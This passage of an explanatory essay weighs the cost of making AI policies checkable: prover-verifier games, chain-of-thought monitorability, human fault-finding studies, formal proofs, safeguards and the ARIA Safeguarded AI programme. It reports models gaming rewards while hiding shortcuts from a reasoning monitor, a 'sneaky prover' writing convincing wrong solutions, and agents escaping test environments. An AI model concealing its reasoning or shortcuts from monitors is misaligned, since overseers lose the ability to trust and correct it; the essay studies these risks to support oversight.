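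The size of the verifier also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check. With a verifier as large as the prover, solutions were accurate but again hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor training settings as the cause of these failures, but a verifier can plausibly be too weak to check a solution, or so similar to the prover that the prover can predict its mistakes.

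The game also trains a model, the sneaky prover, to write convincing wrong solutions. Although the training made honest solutions easier to check, people in a pilot test became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the test had design flaws.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kim and Lee split the prover's job between two models. They first train a solver only to get the right answer, then train a translator to rewrite its solution in a form that a small verifier can check. They penalize the translator for changing the final answer. When the solver's answer is wrong, a translation that scores above average loses more reward the higher it scores, but any other translation loses an even larger fixed amount. The translator can therefore still gain by making the solver's mistakes look fairly convincing.

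They tested the models on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the older game | 22.3% |

The solver and the translated solutions differ in accuracy by one problem out of 1,024. Kim and Lee's own version of the older game lowered accuracy by nearly 35 percentage points. If the translated solutions are as checkable as the older game's, almost all of that drop was search loss.

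Nobody has shown that people can check the translated solutions. Kim and Lee did not test them on people, and report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured during training. They also point out that accuracy may also have fallen because the single prover had to write its checkable solution without reasoning first. Letting it reason first might recover much of the accuracy without a separate translator. Kirchner and colleagues had likewise suggested separating a model's reasoning from the proof that its answer is correct.

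The solver was a version of Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and school problems have short solutions. The tax could return on problems whose shortest convincing argument is long, because a translator can't shorten it further. Both experiments also trained the verifier on problems with known answers. An agent that manages someone's email or runs a software project has few such problems to learn from, because people often disagree about the right action or only learn what it was much later.

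With translation, people also still don't read the solver's own reasoning. This does no harm in a mathematics problem, because a solution's validity doesn't depend on how it was produced. It matters more for an agent that could give an acceptable justification for an action it took for another reason.

### Paying for readable reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. It can contain evidence about why a model is about to do something. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how much a monitor can learn from it, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In some evaluations, researchers change a task, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the model's answer. In others, the monitor has to work out which steps a model took to solve a problem,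 or whether it cheated on a coding task.

The main score multiplies the rate at which the monitor flags cases that have the property by the rate at which it clears cases that don't. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of the first group and clears 90 per cent of the second scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing.

In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only the actions and final answers. Models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor. But results varied by subject, and monitors did poorly on one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

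To see what is lost by keeping reasoning readable, OpenAI trained a family of models, varying the compute for their initial training on text by a factor of 100, and then trained them all further on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran each model with different amounts of reasoning and compared models at equal accuracy. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match the accuracy of a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computing for each token it writes, so more of its reasoning can take place inside the network, where a monitor can't read it.

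The smaller model needs more computing in total, and OpenAI calls this extra computing the monitorability tax. The computing for one answer is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights answers a question after 1,000 tokens, and a model with 10 billion weights needs 30,000 tokens to be equally accurate. The smaller model uses a tenth of the computing per token but writes 30 times as many tokens, so its answer takes three times as much computing.

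The developer could instead spend that extra computing on the larger model and let it write 3,000 tokens. The larger model would then probably be somewhat more accurate than the smaller one, but harder to monitor. Choosing the smaller model can therefore mean using more computing for the same ability, or getting less ability from the same computing. OpenAI calls both a "monitorability tax", and describes the loss of ability as small compared with the gain in monitorability.

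This exchange works when the larger model would have reasoned only briefly. If a task needs the largest model to reason for as long as it can, a smaller model may not match it however long it reasons, and the developer would have to give up some capability. Long reasoning can also take more time, which OpenAI's comparison leaves out. OpenAI trained each model only once, and a medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the results. OpenAI also measured ability on the same kinds of task it used in training.

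A way to learn more with less compute is to ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used a hint, and read the reasoning it produces before replying. The extra compute is needed only when someone asks. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, this improved monitoring, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly. Reading the replies alone helped less than reading the reasoning behind them, which suggests that the reasoning contained more relevant information than the replies.

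### When training makes the reasoning less informative

A monitor can use a chain of thought only if the relevant reasoning appears in it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the ability to monitor models this way might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

Google has since published an example from a small training run, not part of any released product, in which the reward depended partly on the model's written reasoning. A penalty for taking shortcuts to a high score therefore also discouraged the model from mentioning them. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning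 them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

The model didn't take fewer shortcuts either. Features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. If the shortcuts themselves increased by that much, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

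In a similar run where the reward didn't depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Developers who want informative reasoning therefore have to give up penalising bad reasoning whenever they see it, which is a tempting way to correct a model. Giving this up may reduce performance or safety, but these runs did not measure that effect.

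Even without such a penalty, written reasoning can become less informative if models need less of it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that frontier models can increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This could raise the monitorability tax, because a smaller model that reasons at length is easier to monitor only while it still has to write its reasoning down.

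Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for containing information about the output that follows, without specifying which kinds of misbehaviour a monitor will look for. The method restored much of the lost monitorability in models whose reasoning had become uninformative under pressure to be brief or to avoid a monitor's attention. In models without this damage, it made safety-related behaviour easier to predict on three benchmarks. A chain of thought that predicts the output well is more useful to a monitor, but it is still a trace of one run, so each new run needs its own check.

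## Whether people catch faults in readable policies, and when a restriction pays

Giving up performance for a readable policy makes sense only if people then find and correct faults they would otherwise have missed. Most researchers who measured the loss did not measure this benefit. Kohler and colleagues, for example, designed their measures of readability to work without human readers, partly because experiments with people are slow and expensive.

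### Noticing a model's mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and, with one exception, the same prediction. Some participants had a model that used only two of the facts, bathrooms and floor area, and others had one that used all eight. Within each group, half saw the model's formula with its coefficients and half saw a black box.

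In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed each of the model's predictions before seeing it. Those who could see the two-fact formula guessed most accurately. But their own final estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people with the eight-fact black box. Everyone would have done better on average by following the model.

The last two flats tested whether people would notice a mistake. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. One of the flats had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model valued it at $700,000 more than the same flat with one bathroom. People who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than people with a black box. The result was the same in the second experiment, which used 750 people and prices closer to the American average.

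The later experiments suggest that the coefficients probably took up attention that people would otherwise have given to the flat. In the third, people estimated the price of every flat before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some people also got a message saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula again did worse, but with it the two groups did about equally well.

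These participants were members of the public judging one case at a time. Transparency made them less likely to notice the model's mistakes, but it helped the researchers predict where the model would fail, which is closer to the job of an expert checking a model before anyone uses it. The researchers picked the unusual flats by reading their own formula. They saw that it put a large value on bathrooms regardless of anything else, and built a case that it would get wrong. They say this would have been harder with a black box.

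### Finding faults in rules and policies

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested a task much closer to auditing a policy. They gave 62 people sets of rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid, where the robot wins by fetching a flag and bringing it home without meeting an opponent. People had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. For example, rules that required the robot to reach the flag and avoid opponents, but not to return home, would be faulty because a plan could obey them and still not win.

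Each person judged 30 rule sets and earned more for correct answers. The rules appeared as a logical formula, indented English text or a decision tree. On average, people were right 45 per cent of the time, and the format made no significant difference. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who approved all of them without reading would have averaged 50 per cent. When a rule set allowed the robot to lose, people were wrong more often than right.

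Only 13 of the 62 were familiar with this kind of logic. Familiarity helped, but MIT News reports that trained people did only slightly better than novices and were far more confident, whether or not they were right. In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried teaching people by having them work through problems. Accuracy averaged 65 per cent, and neither this active learning nor added feedback made a significant difference.

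Most experiments on policies have tested whether people can predict a policy's actions. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) found that people predicted an agent's actions better from a tree than from a text description, although they preferred the text. People with little experience of computing did better with one version of the text. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), people became slower and less accurate as the number of operations in a model increased, which supports limiting a policy's size as well as its form.

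*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) asked 50 people to trace four situations through a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man, then rate how much they trusted it. Someone could trace all four correctly without knowing whether the tree plays well. *ASQ-IT* (2023) tested fault-finding, using simulated drivers with faults such as trying to hit other cars. But it had only 13 participants and compared two ways of watching a driver's behaviour, so nobody read a policy.

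*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) provides the most favourable evidence. In it, experts could read and edit small programs distilled from networks. The evidence still lacks an experiment that plants known faults in policies, gives some experts a readable version and others a network with good testing tools, and counts the faults each group finds.

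### What a proof adds

A proof tool avoids the mistakes people make when they get tired or assume that a rule is probably fine. It can prove, for example, that the one-test policy for bridge maintenance always repairs a bridge with fewer than half its girders in the best condition. The policy repairs a bridge when 5.72s₁ − 0.663s₂ is at most 3.88, where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of girders in the best and second-best condition. If s₁ is less than half, 5.72s₁ is below 2.86, and subtracting 0.663s₂ can't raise the total, so it always stays under 3.88.

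For a larger tree, the tool checks each leaf that has a dangerous action. The tests on the path to a leaf define a region of states, and the tool checks whether that region overlaps the states where the action is forbidden. A tree with 1,000 leaves needs at most 1,000 of these checks, and each one is easy.

Networks are harder to check. In a common design, each internal unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. For any fixed choice of which units output zero, the network reduces to a weighted sum, which is as easy to check as a leaf. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ such choices, which is 1,024 for ten units and more than a million billion for 50. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but the worst case still grows exponentially, in line with the verification times that Kohler and colleagues measured. *Formal Verification is Overrated*,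 a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, argues that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far beyond such tools.

These proofs concern single actions. Proving something about a whole run also requires a model of how the system responds. One method uses a certificate, a quantity that provably moves in the right direction at every step. The unstable ship's distance x from its course doubles at each step unless someone corrects it. With a correction of −1.618x, the next distance is 2x − 1.618x, or 0.382x, so the squared distance shrinks by about 85 per cent at every step and can serve as the certificate. This one calculation covers runs of any length and proves that the ship returns to its course from any starting point if nothing disturbs it.

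The same check works on a neural controller that people can't read, if a tool can show that the chosen quantity shrinks from every state in some range. Finding a suitable quantity is the hard part. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, describes training networks to find certificates for systems too complicated to solve by hand, and using a small trusted program to check them.

Proofs have been rare because they take so much effort. Ammann notes that this effort has historically scaled poorly with a system's size, although verified software did hold up when professional attackers tested it on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that AI agents have now reduced the effort of machine verification so much that it speeds up development instead of slowing it. This is one specialist's experience, but it fits the rapid progress on verified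 code since 2025.

### Proving the wrong thing

A proof is only as good as its specification and its model of the world. Suppose a self-driving car has a safeguard that brakes as soon as the distance to a stationary obstacle falls to

vt + v² / (2b)

where v is the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes act and b the braking rate. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, this comes to 10 + 40 = 50 metres. A tool can prove that the car always stops in time. On ice, however, b might be only 2, and the car would need 110 metres. If the safeguard still waits until 50 metres, the car hits the obstacle at more than 15 metres per second. The proof contains no mistake, but its assumption about the road is false. It also covers nothing that the specification leaves out, such as the car behind.

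With a proof, people therefore have to check the specification instead of the policy. That can be much less work, because "stop before the obstacle" is much shorter than a policy for driving. But people still have to find the specification's faults, and the rule sets that Siu and colleagues' participants wrongly approved were specifications of this kind. Language models don't yet solve this problem either. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, the formal rules they produce from ordinary language are usually well formed but often don't mean what the person intended.

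Showing people examples works better than showing them formulas. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, give the case of a developer who asks GPT-5 for a pattern that recognises dates written as day, month, year. It returned

```
^(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])-(\d{4})$
```

This pattern swaps the day and month, so its first part allows only 01 to 12. Few people would notice this by reading the pattern, but anyone would on learning that it rejects 25-12-2025.

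Their tool generates several candidate patterns and finds examples on which the candidates give different results. The user says which examples are acceptable, and the tool drops any candidate that conflicts with two of the answers. This made people significantly more accurate on text patterns and on rules about who may access a computer system. On rules about the order of events, it let novices match people with training. The method needs a language in which a program can compute where two candidates differ, which is itself a reason to restrict the form of a rule. It also needs examples that a person can judge at a glance, which a long run of a complicated system may not provide.

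### The break-even point

Suppose a restricted policy gives up 4 units of value a year, and a serious fault has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a loss of 500 units. The expected loss from the fault is then 10 units a year. If checking catches half of such faults, it prevents 5 units of expected loss a year, so the restriction brings a net gain of 1 unit. That becomes a net loss of 1 unit if checking catches only 30 per cent, because it then prevents just 3 units of expected loss.

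In general, a restriction pays when

q × p × H > L

where q is the share of faults that checking catches, p the yearly chance of harm, H the size of the harm and L the yearly loss of performance. Here the break-even value of q is 4/10, or 40 per cent. It moves a great deal with the size of the harm:

| Harm | Expected harm per year | Share of faults that checking must catch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | Cannot pay |
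| 200 | 4 | 100% |
| 500 | 10 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 4% |

Rudin's proposed rule avoids this calculation because it applies only when L is zero. When L is positive, someone has to estimate all four quantities, and q is easy to overestimate. It is the share of faults that people catch only because the policy is readable. If ordinary testing would catch 20 per cent of the faults in a network, and reading raises this to 50 per cent, then q is 30 per cent and the restriction in the first example isn't worthwhile.

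More reviewers can catch more faults. If two people each independently catch 30 per cent of faults, together they catch 51 per cent (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). But reviewers who share a tendency to approve what they read will often miss the same faults. Siu and colleagues' participants caught fewer than half of the rule sets that allowed a loss. If that is typical, a restriction with a break-even point of 40 per cent may or may not be worthwhile, while one with a break-even point of 4 per cent almost certainly would be.

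The probability p may be even less certain, since there are no data on a fault that nobody has found. If p is 0.2 per cent instead of 2 per cent, a harm of 500 can never justify the restriction, and a harm of 5,000 justifies it only if checking catches at least 40 per cent of faults.

The table also rests on the assumption that the lost performance is something like money or speed. In aircraft collision avoidance, worse performance means more collisions, so L grows along with H. If the loss consists entirely of extra collisions, the harm per collision cancels out of the inequality, and the restriction is worthwhile only if checking prevents more collisions than the weaker policy causes.

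### Restricting less of the system

Putting the whole policy into a checkable form often loses more capability than any other restriction. The loss can be almost zero on small tasks, but on a running robot, even trees far too large to read earned 44 per cent less reward than the network.

A second option is to use a network for perception and make only the decision-making readable. In Qian and colleagues' tests on two Atari games, a network turns the screen into 16 numbers, and a tree uses them to choose an action. For two of the three training methods, the trees matched the network's score on Ms. Pac-Man almost exactly and came within 3 per cent of it on Road Runner. With the third method, the network always took the same action, so matching it is trivial.

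But the 16 numbers have no known meaning. The first test in the printed tree for Ms. Pac-Man is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and nobody can tell whether that test is sensible. The trees that earned the scores were also larger than the three-level versions that Qian and colleagues print. A layer like this keeps the performance but gives a reader little that they can check for faults. If the network has to report named objects instead, the decisions become meaningful, but performance can drop a great deal because the network has to recognise the objects, as happened in Boxing.

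The third option leaves the policy unrestricted and puts a simple verified safeguard around it. Ammann describes a design with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The monitor switches control to the backup when the main controller is about to leave the safe range, and the proof covers the three parts together.

This restriction reduces performance only while the backup is in control. Suppose the main controller scores 100 units a year and the backup would score 60. If the backup is in control 1 per cent of the time, the loss is 0.4 units, compared with 40 if it were always in control. False alarms matter most here, because an oversensitive monitor that hands over control 10 per cent of the time raises the loss to 4 units.

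A safeguard blocks only the dangers that its designers specified, so it may prevent fewer harms than a full audit, but it can still produce a larger net gain. In the first example, a fully readable policy lost 4 units and caught half the faults, for a net gain of 1 unit. A safeguard that loses 0.5 units and stops 30 per cent of the harm gains 2.5 units. The readable policy becomes the better choice when the harm exceeds 875 units, because catching the extra 20 per cent of faults then outweighs losing the extra 3.5 units. Designers can also combine the two, using a readable policy only for the most dangerous decisions.

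Safeguards work best when a safe action is always available, such as stopping a car. Language-model agents often have no such action. Monitoring an agent as it runs is the only approach in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* that companies have demonstrably put into production, but its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. The survey highlights a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safe result. For example, an agent that has taken money from one account may do more damage if a monitor stops it before it credits the other.

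### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plan for verified safeguards is Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves an AI system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing.

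*Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Its main example is an earlier proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove their products safe for people. Nobody knows enough biology to formally specify that kind of safety, and the talk estimates that learning enough would take a thousand years of progress.

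*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an online essay, similarly argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to reason from. One reply is that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Another is that the proposals include proving much narrower properties, such as that a DNA machine cannot make certain pathogens.

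The replies are right about narrow properties. A program can check a DNA order against a list of forbidden sequences, and a proof about that check requires no biology. But the check gives no protection against a pathogen that isn't on the list. Proofs of narrower properties are more believable but cover less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that methods for putting numerical limits on dangerous behaviour are not yet practical for the most capable models.

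The British government's research agency ARIA built a programme on the idea, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million. The programme's original thesis, from early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and transport under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions in this way.

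Both aims changed. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced the end of a strand that would have trained specialised AI systems to write the models and proofs. Dalrymple expected that ordinary frontier models would soon be able to do this without the programme's help. ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source verification tools. It later dropped a planned funding round for physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann, the new director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

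The programme continues until the end of 2027, and these changes don't show that its mathematics failed. AI progress has helped the technical side of the plan by making proofs easier to produce. But it has undermined ARIA's political hope of offering guarded access as an alternative to general-purpose chat systems. ARIA says that events have disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

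### Competition and evasion

ARIA's experience supports the general argument that people will evade burdensome restrictions or buy from someone who doesn't apply them. *Formal Verification is Overrated* predicts that hand-checkable software will lose to machine learning at the things machine learning does best. It also questions whether developers can stay safe by offering only tools that give advice. A user can ask such a tool for the best next action, carry it out automatically and repeat, which turns the tool into an agent.

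The break-even example shows why a company might refuse a restriction that benefits society. Checking that catches half the faults saves 5 units and costs 4. But if the company would pay for only a fifth of the harm, and other people would bear the rest, checking saves the company just 1 unit and still costs it 4. It has no reason to accept the restriction unless a law requires it or makes the company liable for the full harm.

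The usual reply is that aviation and medicine accept such burdens. Airlines carry equipment and follow procedures that make flying more expensive, and drug companies run long trials before they can sell anything. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds a commercial reason in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), arguing that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents, including agents that broke out of test environments, have damaged that trust.

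The precedent is real, but it depends on conditions that AI only partly meets. An airline can't fly passengers in an uncertified aircraft, and all its competitors bear the same costs. Accidents are public, and investigators can usually find the cause. But anyone with enough computing power can copy and run an AI model whose weights are public. The comparison is therefore strongest for products whose access a regulator already controls, such as aircraft, medical devices and cars, and weakest for general-purpose software.

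Aviation and medicine also spend money mainly on evidence of performance rather than on readability. Regulators certified ACAS X, whose table nobody can read, based on simulations and tests, and they approve drugs based on tr ​results even when nobody fully understands how the drug works. These industries show that companies will accept expensive safety rules, but they don't show that companies will accept a worse product because it is easier to inspect.

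Evasion matters more when the restriction's net benefit is small. In the first example, each complying user gains 1 unit a year. If evaders switch to an unchecked policy with twice the expected harm, 20 units instead of 10, the restriction does more harm than good once more than about 9 per cent of users evade it. With a harm of 5,000, each complying user gains 46 units and each evader adds 100 units of expected harm, so the restriction does more good than harm until about 32 per cent evade it.

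A restriction that reduces performance less also gives people less reason to evade it. A user gains 4 units of performance a year by abandoning the fully readable policy, but only half a unit by removing the safeguard. A regulator that can't watch every user therefore has a good reason to prefer the safeguard, even if it catches fewer faults.
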